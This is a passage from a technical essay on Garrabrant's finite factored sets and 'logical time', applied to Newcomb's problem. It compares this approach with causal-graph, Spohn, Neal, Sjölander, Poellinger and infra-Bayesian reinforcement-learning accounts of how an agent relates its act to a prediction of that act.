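Garrabrant starts with a set of observable worlds, which an observer can tell apart. A model of them is a finite factored set and a function that maps each element of the factored set to an observable world. Several elements can map to the same observable world, so a model can contain hidden factors.

The observer's evidence is an "orthogonality database", a list of which pairs of variables are orthogonal and which are not, in some cases given a third variable. The observer can conclude that X is strictly before Y if this holds in every model that fits the list, however many hidden factors the model has.

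The observer gets this list from probabilities. By the fundamental theorem, dependent variables can't be orthogonal. But variables with a common factor can be independent by coincidence, so Garrabrant assumes that the probabilities are "in general position", meaning that they contain no such coincidences. On AXRP, he suggested treating every observed independence as an orthogonality and checking whether the results contradict one another. He also said the method makes most sense for a trial that someone can repeat many times. An agent that meets a predictor only once would therefore have to rely on other agents' encounters.

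### Two bits and whether they match

Garrabrant's first example has only two binary variables, X and Y. Let V be whether they match, so that V is in effect their exclusive-or. He assumes two things:

1. X is orthogonal to V.
2. V is not orthogonal to itself.

The second assumption means that V has a non-empty history. It rules out the case where the bits always match or always differ, which would make X and Y the same partition.

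These assumptions are enough to put X strictly before Y. The talk *Finite Factored Sets* has a short proof:

1. Y and V together determine X, so every factor in X's history is in Y's history or V's.
2. X and V have no factor in common, so X's whole history must be in Y's.
3. X and Y together determine V. By the same reasoning, V's whole history must also be in Y's.
4. V's history contains at least one factor, and that factor isn't in X's history. So Y's history contains everything in X's and something more.

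If X also varies, the same argument puts V strictly before Y. The observer recorded X and Y and worked out V from them, but the evidence suggests that X and V are the more basic pair.

Garrabrant illustrates this with a version of the philosopher Nelson Goodman's "grue". A symbol is either 0 or 1 and, independently, either blue or green. It is grue if it is a green 0 or a blue 1. Someone who recorded only the number and whether the symbol was grue could use this argument to discover that the number comes before the grueness, and that colour is a better concept than grue. This order is conceptual rather than temporal, and the same could be true of an order inferred for a decision and a prediction.

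### An act and its prediction

Let A be the act, P the prediction, and M whether they differ, so that P = A xor M. By Garrabrant's argument, the act comes strictly before the prediction if the predictor is sometimes wrong and M is independent of A, meaning that the predictor's error rate is the same for agents who take one box and agents who take both. If its error rate is instead the same for both forecasts, the prediction comes first.

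We can test this on the three predictors, using the same rates of slips and errors as before but looking only at the acts and forecasts.

| Predictor | Wrong when agent takes one box | Wrong when agent takes both | Wrong when forecast is one box | Wrong when forecast is both | Order the records support |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy scan | 9.1% | 23.5% | 11.8% | 18.8% | None |
| Perfect scan | 4.5% | 20.6% | 10% | 10% | Prediction before act |
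| Simulation | 5% | 5% | 2.6% | 9.3% | Act before prediction |

All three answers agree with the order in the full model, though the records contain nothing about dispositions, slips or how the predictor works.

In the simulation case, agents take only the big box 66% of the time. If they did so exactly half the time, every error rate in the simulation's row would be 5%, so M would be independent of both the act and the prediction. One independence puts the act first and the other puts the prediction first. No model can fit both, because M would share no factor with the act or the prediction, even though the two together determine it. At least one of the independences must be a coincidence, but we can't tell which from the records. A perfect scan of agents who slip 5% of the time would produce the same records if their dispositions were evenly split.

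If A is only slightly unfair, the order is hard to detect. When 51% of agents take only the big box, the simulation's error rates for its two forecasts are about 4.8% and 5.2%. The expected difference between these rates would reach twice its standard error only after over 50,000 encounters, compared with about 250 at the original 66%.

The method can also miss an order that exists. If the simulation were wrong about 5% of one-boxers and 8% of two-boxers, neither independence would hold, and the records would support no order.

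A more serious problem is that someone might have tuned the predictor. Suppose a scan never misreads agents who are disposed to take both boxes, but misreads 13.8% of those disposed to take one. With the same dispositions and slips as before, it is wrong about 17.7% of agents whichever act they perform. The method then puts the act before the prediction, although the scan doesn't detect slips and neither variable is before the other. General position is a less reasonable assumption about a device that someone has adjusted to equalize its error rates than it is about coins.

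Further variables can extend the order. In Garrabrant's second example, a third bit depends on Y and on something else. For Newcomb's problem, suppose the predictor sometimes bungles the filling of the big box. Once we know the forecast, the contents still vary but are independent of both the act and the forecasting error. If we don't know the forecast, the contents depend on each of them. Together with the independence of A and M, this puts the act before the forecast and the forecast before the contents. The forecast still comes before the contents if the predictor bungles one kind of filling more often than the other.

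### What causal graphs can conclude from two variables

The usual method for inferring a causal graph looks for independences among a given set of variables. With only A and P, it can test only whether the two are independent. If they are, the simplest graph has no arrow between them. If they are dependent, A could cause P, P could cause A, or a hidden common cause could affect both. All three graphs fit, so the method can't determine the order.

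Garrabrant argues that starting from a fixed list of variables makes it easy to miss the next question, whether A is independent of A xor P. Someone who thought to add M as a third variable could recover much of the answer with a causal graph. A and M are independent, but each is statistically dependent on P, and they become dependent on each other once we know P. If there are no hidden common causes, the only graph that shows this pattern is A → P ← M. Factored sets have an advantage in this example because they include every variable definable on the observable worlds, so nobody has to think of M first.

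Garrabrant and colleagues credit Ciarán Lee and Robert Spekkens with an earlier method that uses functions of two binary variables to infer causes, though it doesn't extend to larger sets of variables.

*A Theory of Structural Independence* (Mayer, 2024) extends Garrabrant's example to real numbers. If V₁ is independent of V₁ + V₂, and this isn't a coincidence, then V₁ is an ancestor of V₂ in the underlying causal model, provided each variable in the model has some noise of its own. The same proof works for any operation that can be undone, as addition can by subtraction. For instance, if the error in a forecast of someone's donation is independent of the amount donated, the donation comes before the forecast. The fair-coin problem doesn't arise here because, when the variances are finite, the covariance between the forecast and its error equals the variance of the error, so they can't be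 independent unless the error is constant.

Experimenting on the agent would not be a better way to find the order than using records. Suppose someone tossed a coin in the deliberation room, made the agent act on the result, and checked whether the forecast still matched. The coin would be a new factor that the predictor had no chance to examine. The experiment would show that the forecast doesn't follow the forced act, which we already know because the forecast was made earlier. It would not show whether the forecast follows the act the agent would otherwise have performed.

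### Factored space models

In 2024, Garrabrant and colleagues restated the theory in terms of probability. They replaced partitions with random variables, which assign a value to each world. A factored space is a set of worlds written as a product, and its "background variables" give each world's position along each factor.

| Finite factored sets | Factored space models |
|---|---|
| Partition | Random variable |
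| Factor | Background variable |
| Orthogonal | Structurally independent |
| X is before Y | X is before Y in structural time |
| Fundamental theorem | Soundness and completeness of structural independence |

Structural independence is so named because it comes from how a process works rather than from particular numbers. Two variables are independent in the ordinary sense if neither provides information about the other, and structurally independent if they don't depend on the same source of randomness. Structural time compares histories just as before. Garrabrant and colleagues think that defining it through structural independence justifies calling it time, but they leave the philosophical argument for later.

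A factored space model of some observations consists of a factored space and a function from its worlds to the observations. The model fits if some distribution that keeps the background variables independent produces the observed probabilities. A model with a single factor that lists every possible observation always fits, but in that model all variables that aren't constant tie in structural time. So to get evidence for an order, we also have to require the model to explain the independences.

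The main theorem restates the fundamental theorem, but Garrabrant and colleagues also strengthen it. An independence counts as structural if it holds throughout even a small region of the distributions that respect the factors. Every factor's probabilities must be able to vary a little within that region.

We could detect such coincidences by comparing groups of agents with different tendencies. In the simulation case, if agents are equally likely to take one box or both, M is independent of both the act and the forecast. In a second group where 66% of agents take one box, M is independent only of the act. The comparison would also expose the tuned scan. If half the agents in a new group were disposed to take one box, the scan would be wrong about 22% of those who took one box and 9% of those who took both. Because the groups differ in only some of the probabilities, comparing them can show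 that an independence isn't structural, but can't prove that one is.

Garrabrant and colleagues don't apply any of this to a decision and a forecast of it. They mention agents only at the end, as systems "whose actions are caused by their model of the consequences", and hope the theory will help people understand them. Mayer's paper, revised in April 2025, applies structural independence to causal models in general and doesn't discuss decisions or predictions. No follow-up from 2026 seems to discuss them either.

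### Can a program always find the order?

The proof for two bits is short, but an agent would need a method that works for any list of evidence. To confirm that X comes before Y, the method must in effect check every model that fits, and a model can have any number of hidden factors. In 2021, Garrabrant said it wasn't clear whether this problem is decidable, meaning whether some program always finishes with the right answer.

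If X doesn't have to come before Y, some finite model shows this, and a program that searches through ever larger models will eventually find it. The search never ends if X does have to come before Y. A second program could search for proofs like the one above, but to guarantee that it would find one in these cases, someone would have to show that every correct conclusion has such a proof.

A limit on the size of the models would also be enough. For any number of observable worlds, models can differ in only finitely many ways that matter, because there are finitely many variables and finitely many ways for their histories to overlap. So checking models up to some maximum size is always enough, but Garrabrant's paper doesn't give a way to compute that size.

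In an undated comment under *using finite factored sets for causal representation*, a LessWrong discussion, a researcher said they were writing up a proof that finite temporal inference is decidable. They expected to publish it within about a month, probably under the name "Logical Time Theory". No such proof seems to have appeared, and Mayer's list of further work doesn't mention the question, so it is probably best to treat it as open. Even if finite temporal inference is decidable, that might not help an agent much, because a program that always finishes can still be too slow to use.

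### Infinitely many factors

Many quantities that a predictor might measure, such as a voltage in the brain, vary continuously, so a realistic model may need infinite sets. The fundamental theorem can fail for infinite sets, as another example with an endless sequence of bits shows. Suppose each bit is a factor. The answers to "Is every bit 0?" and "Is every bit 1?" each depend on all the bits, so the two questions shouldn't count as orthogonal.

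But "every bit is 0" and "every bit is 1" are independent in every distribution that makes the bits independent. If "every bit is 0" has positive probability, the probability that a bit is 0 must approach 1 for later bits, so "every bit is 1" has probability zero. At least one of the two events therefore always has probability zero, and an event with probability zero is independent of every event.

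Mayer repairs the theorem by considering only distributions that give probability zero to the same events as a reference distribution. Mayer's histories ignore differences that have probability zero. If the reference distribution treats each bit as a fair coin, both answers are "no" with probability 1, so both questions have empty histories and are orthogonal after all.

With this change, the theorem holds for any number of factors, including continuous ones. But a variable's history now depends on which events have probability zero under the reference distribution. Mayer shows with an example that no single definition of history can agree with the repaired one for every reference distribution.

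Garrabrant had hoped that infinite factored sets would also provide a theory of continuous time. Mayer thinks the theory very likely extends to processes that move in steps, where someone can alter the probabilities of one step without changing those of the others. In a continuous process, the probabilities over different stretches of time constrain one another, and Mayer says it is unclear how to proceed.

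### Logical facts

Repeated trials can't reveal the order of two mathematical facts, because each fact is the same every time. A logical inductor's probabilities for unproved statements might provide the distribution that trials can't. The inductor gives some probability to combinations of statements that later prove impossible, so a digit of π could have a non-empty history. An agent might then learn from these probabilities whether the output of its own decision function comes before the predictor's forecast, which Yudkowsky and Soares have to assume.

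Garrabrant says that inferring "logical causality" in this way was one of the first uses he and his colleagues considered for logical induction. They thought of using causal graphs, but he now believes that approach was bound to fail because so many logical statements determine one another. He thinks factored sets are much closer to what is needed, but "still far from ready".

The main obstacle he describes is a distribution that gives four worlds a probability of 1/4 each. Suppose an inductor has no information about two distant digits of π. It will give each of the four combinations of odd and even a probability near 1/4. Three questions about the digits are whether the first is even, whether the second is even, and whether the two have the same parity. Any two of the answers are independent of each other, but together they determine the third.

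If we treat these independences as orthogonalities, no two of the questions can share a factor. Each question's history must also lie within the combined histories of the other two, so all three histories would have to be empty. The answers would then be certain, but the inductor is completely unsure of them. A variable that is orthogonal to each of two others is also orthogonal to the pair, a rule called composition. Ordinary independence can violate this rule, as it does in the uniform distribution on four worlds.

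This is the fair-coin problem again, with M also at 1/2. It is worse for logical facts because an inductor with no reason to favour either answer will often give both a probability of about 1/2, whereas a fair act would be unusual in a large set of records. Learning more doesn't necessarily help, because if the inductor becomes certain that the forecast matches the act, the two become the same partition and neither can come first. The inductor could find an order only while it was still unsure of the forecast's accuracy and already gave one act a higher probability than the other.

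On AXRP, Garrabrant described the difficulty as a conflict with rational probabilities, such as 1/2 and 1/4. Filan added that a computer can output only countably many probabilities, so a theory that excludes special cases might exclude every probability a computer can output. That seems too pessimistic, because 0.51 is rational and easy to compute, and it removes the coincidence in the case of the fair act. The difficulty comes from particular equalities, although approximate equalities also matter to anyone estimating the probabilities.

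Garrabrant's tentative remedy is to add symmetries to a factored set. A rule that heads and tails are interchangeable, for instance, would make a coin fair by design instead of by coincidence. He expected that the fundamental theorem wouldn't carry over in the same form. For example, if a symmetry makes the dime fair, the penny's result and whether the coins match are independent in every distribution the structure allows, even though both depend on the penny. Independence would then no longer imply that two histories are separate, and Garrabrant wasn't sure how inference would work without that.

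## Accounts that manage without a second order of time

An order of dependence is hard to learn from records and even harder to establish for mathematical facts. Several accounts of Newcomb's problem use only the ordinary order of events, and some of them still recommend taking just the big box.

### Holding the prediction fixed

Causal decision theory assumes that the act can't change what's in the big box. Taking both boxes then earns $1,000 more however likely the big box is to be full, so the agent doesn't need to know how accurate the predictor is.

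Neal defends this reasoning for predictors that sort people into categories. Suppose 80% of people belong to a group in which 5% take one box, and the rest belong to a group in which 55% do. The predictor forecasts one-boxing for everyone in the second group and for about 14% of the first, chosen at random. It is then right about 77% of the time, both for people who take one box and for people who take both. That is well above the 50.05% at which the one-boxing argument starts to work, yet the predictor knows nothing about how any individual deliberates.

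In an even simpler case, which Neal calls an impersonal Newcomb problem, the predictor makes a single forecast for the whole population. It fills every big box if most people take one box, and otherwise leaves them all empty. Participants know that 80% of people make the same choice, but not which one. Someone who initially thought either majority equally likely and who takes one box should be 80% confident that it is full, because their own choice is evidence of what the majority does. Taking one box therefore has an expected value of $800,000, and taking both has an expected value of $201,000. But whichever choice the majority makes, people who take both boxes get $1,000 more than people who take one.

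One-boxers ask two-boxers why they aren't rich if they are so rational. This objection has no force in the impersonal problem, because the two-boxers are always the richer group. It has some force when there are several categories, because two-boxers are then poorer on average. But within any one category, everyone has the same chance of a full box, so two-boxers again get $1,000 more on average.

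Writers on logical time can agree with most of this. A forecast based on categories depends on other people's past choices and on facts about the agent's background. It does not depend, even indirectly, on the agent's own decision, so the dependence order also lets the agent treat the forecast as fixed.

### When the predictor runs a simulation

The case of a simulated participant is more interesting, because Neal gets one-boxing out of causal decision theory. Neal assumes that an accurate simulation of someone's thoughts would be conscious, so that a participant can't tell whether they are the person or the simulation. They should give each possibility a probability of 1/2. If they are the person, taking one box instead of both costs $1,000. If they are the simulation, it puts $1,000,000 in the real box. The average gain from taking one box is

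1/2 × $1,000,000 − 1/2 × $1,000 = $499,500.

By the clock, the simulation chooses before the predictor fills the box and the person chooses afterwards. The agent is just unsure which of the two choices it is making, so the calculation doesn't need a second order of time.

This account works only if the simulation cares whether the real person gets rich. Neal accepts that causal decision theory would recommend taking both boxes to participants who, if simulated, wouldn't care, but he doubts that such indifference is coherent.

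Consciousness seems to be a bigger difficulty. If a simulation had no experiences, participants would know they weren't the simulation. Neal thinks they should then treat its output like a forecast based on categories, which means taking both boxes, although Neal doesn't argue for this at length. On this view, two predictors could run the same calculation and get the same answer, yet the right choice would differ if only one of the calculations was conscious. Consciousness makes no difference in the dependence order, because either forecast would have been different if the agent's reasoning had led to the other choice.

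The same disagreement arises when a predictor uses a shortcut. The earlier agent adds up the numbers from 1 to 1,000 and takes only the big box if the total is even. A predictor that uses the formula n(n + 1)/2 never imitates the addition, so the agent has no reason to suspect that it is inside the predictor. Neal says it is hard to know whether any predictor falls between one that uses statistical categories and one that runs a conscious simulation. There may be none for humans, who are the main subject of Neal's paper, but the formula is an example for a simple program. Neal briefly discusses artificial participants and says that the correct decision for them might not be the same as for humans.

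Neal also has an argument against treating the person and the simulation as a single chooser. Suppose the predictor runs three simulations, each with its own randomness, and goes by the majority. A simulated choice then matters only if the other two simulations split. If every version takes one box with probability p, the gain from taking one box equals the loss when

3/4 × 2p(1 − p) × $1,000,000 = 1/4 × $1,000,

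which gives p ≈ 0.99983. Randomizing at this rate earns about eight cents more than always taking one box. The amount is trivial, but Neal takes it to refute the idea that all the versions must choose alike.

It refutes that idea about their acts. But the calculation assumes that every version uses the same p, as one would expect if the versions shared a decision function that outputs a probability. In a footnote on a related problem, Neal wonders whether a sufficiently accurate simulation would be distinct from the real participant at all. If it weren't, the prediction would "in some sense" not precede the participant's choice. This is very close to Garrabrant's view of logical time.

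### Which decision theory should people learn?

*A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (Sjölander 2026) also keeps the physical order, but compares decision theories instead of acts. It judges a theory by how much money people would get on average if a policy-maker could make them all follow that theory, perhaps by teaching it.

The model of Newcomb's problem has an equation for each variable, so that the variable's causes and some independent noise determine its value. The main variables are:

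- G, the facts about the agent that the predictor uses, such as age, sex and education.
- D, the agent's decision theory, which may depend on G.
- Y, the prediction, which depends on G and may depend on D. It is 1 for two-boxing and 0 for one-boxing.
- A, the act, which depends on G, D and the agent's beliefs. It is also 1 for two-boxing and 0 for one-boxing.

The payoff is xA + z(1 − Y), where x is $1,000 and z is $1,000,000. No arrow runs from A to Y, because the prediction comes before the act in clock time.

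People who follow causal decision theory take both boxes in this model. People who follow evidential decision theory, which averages payoffs as the one-boxing argument does, take only the big box if the predictor is accurate enough. Let Δ be how much more likely the predictor is to forecast two-boxing if everyone follows causal instead of evidential decision theory. Following the causal theory gains each person $1,000 from the small box but loses them an average of $1,000,000 × Δ from the big one. It therefore does better only if Δ < x/z, which is 0.001 with these payoffs.

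A predictor that uses only age, sex and education has a Δ of zero, because teaching people a new theory changes none of these. Everyone should then learn causal decision theory, however accurate the predictor has been so far. Suppose instead that the predictor also uses eye movements, body language or neural activity that a person's decision theory affects. If teaching everyone the causal theory raised the chance of a two-boxing forecast from 5% to 95%, each person would win $899,000 less on average.

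Sjölander also proposes a "personal decision theory", under which agents maximize what they themselves would get rather than the population average. It beats every other theory if agents have correct beliefs and their decision theory affects their payoff only through their act. Newcomb's problem can violate the second condition, because a decision theory may also affect the payoff through the prediction. This states precisely what is unusual about the problem without mentioning logical time.

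But the best theory to teach people before the predictor examines them may not settle what they should do afterwards. Someone could accept that a policy-maker should produce one-boxers and still reason, once in front of the boxes, that taking both earns $1,000 more. Sjölander's measure doesn't address that reasoning, but functional decision theory is meant to, by having the person choose as if they were still setting the variable that the predictor examined.

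### A decision made before the forecast

In *Reversing 30 years of discussion*, Spohn (2012) argues that causal decision theorists should take one box. He had defended two-boxing since 1976. He separates the decision from the act, whereas most graphs of Newcomb's problem combine them in one node.

He explains the idea with Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle. A scientist offers someone $10,000 if, by midnight, they intend to drink a toxin at noon the next day. The toxin would make them feel awful for a few hours but do no lasting harm. A brain scanner checks the intention, and they keep the money whether or not they drink. By noon, the scan is already over, so drinking would gain them nothing. If they can foresee this, it seems they can't sincerely intend to drink.

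Spohn grants this for someone who will only decide at noon, but the scientist asked for a decision before midnight. An early decision causes both the scanner's reading and the act, and $10,000 is worth a few hours of sickness, so the person should decide to drink. At noon, they drink without thinking about it again, because for Spohn being decided includes refusing to reconsider.

His graph for Newcomb's problem has the same shape. Write B* for the decision, B for the act, P for the prediction and M for the money:

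- B* → B → M
- B* → P → M

The decision is a common cause of the act and the prediction, so someone choosing the value of B* should choose one-boxing. Every arrow is ordinary causation and runs forward in time.

Ellery Eells had earlier drawn a graph in which an unknown factor X affects the prediction directly and affects the act only through the decision. In that graph, anyone who knows what they have decided learns nothing more about X by acting on that decision, so they should take both boxes. Whether to take one box therefore depends on whether the decision itself influences the prediction or something further back influences both.

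Spohn compares Eells's graph to the smoking lesion. He compares his own graph to a story in which the desire to smoke itself causes cancer, by some route other than smoking. In that story, a rational person should not have the desire.

If we remove the decision, B*, from Spohn's graph, an arrow has to represent the connection it made between the act, B, and the prediction, P. In an ordinary causal graph, removing a common cause leaves an arrow from its earlier effect to its later one, which here would run from the prediction to the act. But an act has no causes in a graph that an agent uses to choose it, so Spohn modifies the rule and draws a "shadow arrow" from the act to the prediction. This looks like backward causation, but it only represents the fact that the removed decision caused both.

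Spohn's account is probably the best available reply to logical time. The shadow arrow puts the act before the prediction, as writers on logical time want, and Spohn explains the arrow using only causes and clock time. Someone who accepts his explanation can treat the second order as a convenient summary of a larger graph with a single order.

Spohn's explanation requires the decision to come before the forecast, but participants who first hear about the boxes in the deliberation room don't seem to have decided anything yet. Spohn suggests that they were committed to one box all along and discover this by deliberating, just as people who have never thought about polar bears in Africa already believe that there are none. He admits that this may be the weak part of his account, and Neal objects to it on the grounds that people do change their minds.

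Writers on logical time can keep Spohn's graph without dating the decision before the examination if they replace the decision in the graph with the agent's disposition. The agent then doesn't have to find an earlier moment when it secretly decided.

### The same graph without a date

Functional decision theory and its predecessor, Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory, replace Spohn's early decision with the output of an abstract computation. Sjölander's model also has a node above the act and the prediction. Sjölander compares this node to the decision-algorithm variable in a later paper on functional decision theory.

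| Account | Node above the act and the prediction | When it takes its value |
|---|---|---|
| Sjölander | The agent's decision theory | Before the prediction |
| Spohn | The agent's decision | Before the prediction |
| Yudkowsky and Soares | The output of the agent's decision function | At no particular time |

For a single decision, the third row seems to be just the dependence order under another name. When an agent following functional decision theory sets the function's output, it recalculates exactly the logical future that Garrabrant's definition gives that output. Yudkowsky and Soares mostly describe this without the word "time", and could do so entirely.

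Functional decision theory takes the arrows as given, while Garrabrant's later work is an attempt to derive them, for example from a choice of factors or a pattern of independences. Functional decision theory also has no counterpart to the derivation order. Its graph shows that the forecast depends on the decision, but not whether an agent with limited time will work out the forecast first.

Neal poses a dilemma for functional decision theory when the predictor uses categories. If the theory recommends taking both boxes, its followers will usually find the big box empty, and its supporters can no longer argue that it makes people richer than causal decision theory does. If it recommends taking one box, it must do so because the earlier participants whose choices the predictor recorded count as running the agent's decision function. The agent would then have to imagine all their choices changing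 along with its own, which Neal finds rather extravagant.

The first option seems better. The theory then loses an argument from average winnings, which was never very good evidence about a predictor that ignores how people decide. It keeps the claim that agents should take account of whatever depends on their decision. The dependence order gives the same verdict, so Neal's dilemma applies equally to it and also does it little harm.

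### A link without a direction

Poellinger (2013), in *Unboxing the Concepts in Newcomb's Paradox*, replies to Spohn with a different addition to causal graphs. He keeps the causal arrows and adds non-causal knowledge, and he too recommends taking one box.

The simplest way to draw such knowledge is as an undirected link between the act and the prediction. When an agent intervenes on its act, it cuts the arrows that lead into the act, as in any causal graph, but keeps this link because it is not causal. Setting the act therefore changes the probability that the big box is full, and the expected payoffs are the same as in the ordinary one-boxing argument.

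But the method doesn't always give the same advice as evidential decision theory. Nobody would add a link between smoking and cancer in the lesion story, so an agent who intervenes on smoking learns nothing about cancer. The modeller therefore has to decide which correlations to represent with links. A plausible criterion is to add a link when the forecast is about this act, but that doesn't distinguish a forecast based on categories from one based on a simulation.

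Garrabrant regarded undirected links as the minimum needed to represent logical entanglement, and Newcomb's problem suggests why we might want more. Suppose an intruder replaces the predictor's forecast with the opposite one before the boxes are filled. If the link survived this intervention, the intruder's action would be evidence about which boxes the agent will take, which it isn't. To avoid this, the link has to survive when someone sets the act but not when someone sets the forecast, which makes it behave like an arrow from the act to the forecast.

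### Letting the predictor read the policy

In reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards, researchers usually assume that the environment responds only to the agent's actions. A policy-dependent environment can also respond to the agent's policy, the rule by which it chooses actions. A predictor in such an environment can read the policy directly, so there is no need to ask whether the act or the prediction comes first.

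*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) tests an agent in an environment of this kind. Infra-Bayesianism is a decision theory for agents whose environment may be too complex for them to model exactly. When the agent has no basis for assigning probabilities to several possible models, it judges each policy by the model in which that policy does worst, and picks the policy with the best worst case.

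In their version of Newcomb's problem, the small box holds $1 and the big box holds $10 or nothing. The agent's policy is to take only the big box with probability p. A predictor of accuracy α, between 0.5 and 1, reads the policy and forecasts one-boxing with probability

p × (2α − 1) + 0.5 × (2 − 2α).

In other words, the forecast follows the policy with probability 2α − 1 and is otherwise a coin toss. The agent gets $10 whenever the forecast is one-boxing and another $1 whenever it takes both boxes, so its average reward is

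p × (20α − 11) + 11 − 10α.

If α is above 0.55, the expected payoff rises with p and the agent should always take one box. If α is below 0.55, it should always take both. At exactly 0.55, every policy earns $5.50. With 90% accuracy, always taking one box earns $9 and always taking both earns $2.

Aryal and colleagues averaged the agent's results over 1,000 episodes at various levels of predictor accuracy. The agent consistently chose the best policy and earned the corresponding reward. Causal decision theory would have taken both boxes every time and missed most of the money whenever the predictor was accurate. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that evidential decision theory would have matched the agent in this problem, but they argue that it does so for the wrong reason.

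The experiment shows that choosing among policies is enough to make a working program one-box, without any notion of logical time. It provides little evidence about infra-Bayesianism in particular. The agent already knew the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so it had nothing to learn and no rival models to guard against. An agent that maximized ordinary expected reward over policies would have chosen the same way.

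Learning the best policy would be harder. Suppose α is 1 and an agent currently takes one box 90% of the time. The predictor forecasts one-boxing in 90% of rounds, whatever the agent does in a particular round. The agent therefore earns an average of $9 when it takes one box and $10 when it takes both. If it learns from these averages, it will take both boxes more often, and the big box will be full less often. Eventually it will take both every time and earn $1, although it could have earned $10 by always taking one. Aryal and colleagues cite a 2021 result by James Bell and others that learners of this type can settle only on "ratifiable" policies, which still look best to an agent already following them.

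In the dependence order, the policy comes before both the forecast and the act, but neither comes before the other. Even a predictor with an accuracy of 1 matches only the agent's probabilities, so if p is 0.5, the forecast agrees with the act only half the time. The agent needs only the formula, so using the dependence order is optional.

### What an agent may take as given

An agent has to hold some facts fixed while it compares its options. Causal decision theory has a clear rule, which is to hold fixed whatever the act doesn't cause, whether or not the agent knows it.

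Neal illustrates the rule with a story by John Pollock, in which the predictor relies on a gene. For $500, the agent can find out which variant of the gene it has. It would take both boxes whatever the answer, so it may as well take both now and save the $500. Arif Ahmed replies that the two situations differ, because the agent's choice is evidence about what is in the box only before the test. The dependence order supports Pollock, because the gene doesn't depend on the choice, but under this order the agent couldn't hold a simulation's result fixed. The order's rule has the same form as the causal one but counts more things as depending on a decision.

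The toxin puzzle shows why a rule is useful. Suppose the person has firmly decided to drink, then learns at noon that the $10,000 is already in their account and that someone has mistakenly put a lethal dose in the glass. They should ignore the first piece of news and act on the second, but a blanket refusal to reconsider would ignore both. Spohn allows agents to choose strategies that respond to later events, so the person could decide to drink unless the dose is lethal. The dependence order explains why this exception is harmless. The mistake doesn't depend on their decision, but the payment does, so planning to stop once the money arrived would have prevented the payment.

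Comparing whole policies would give the same answer, but it can take a lot of work. An agent that might see any one of 20 signals, and has two possible responses to each, has 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 policies. If it observes the signal in Garrabrant's sense, it can choose the 20 responses separately. In Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, the agent doesn't observe the contents in that sense, so it has to consider how its response to a full box affects the forecast. A policy-dependent model contains the same information, but the agent would have to look for it.

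Infra-Bayesian updating addresses part of this question. When an observation rules out some possibilities, the agent adds the value it would have received in them to a running total. In the bet with Omega, a policy of paying contributes −$50 from tails and $5,000 from heads, which gives the original total of $4,950. But the agent then rescales its beliefs. If it has a single probability distribution, rescaling removes the $5,000, and the result is ordinary Bayesian updating. Whether the agent pays therefore depends on whether it compares policies before or after rescaling each one. Aryal and colleagues didn't test a problem of this sort.

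None of these accounts helps much when an agent can discover the forecast just by thinking. A powerful agent facing a weak predictor can compute the forecast before it has finished choosing. Under causal decision theory, the agent then takes the result as given and ends up with $1,000. Under functional decision theory, it keeps treating the forecast as dependent on its choice, even if it must then suppose that a calculation it has already done came out differently. The infra-Bayesian agent avoids the problem because it receives its table of payoffs in advance. An agent that has to work out the table for itself needs to know which calculations to finish before it commits to a policy. Demski's two-stage method specifies this only after a programmer has chosen how early the first stage ends.
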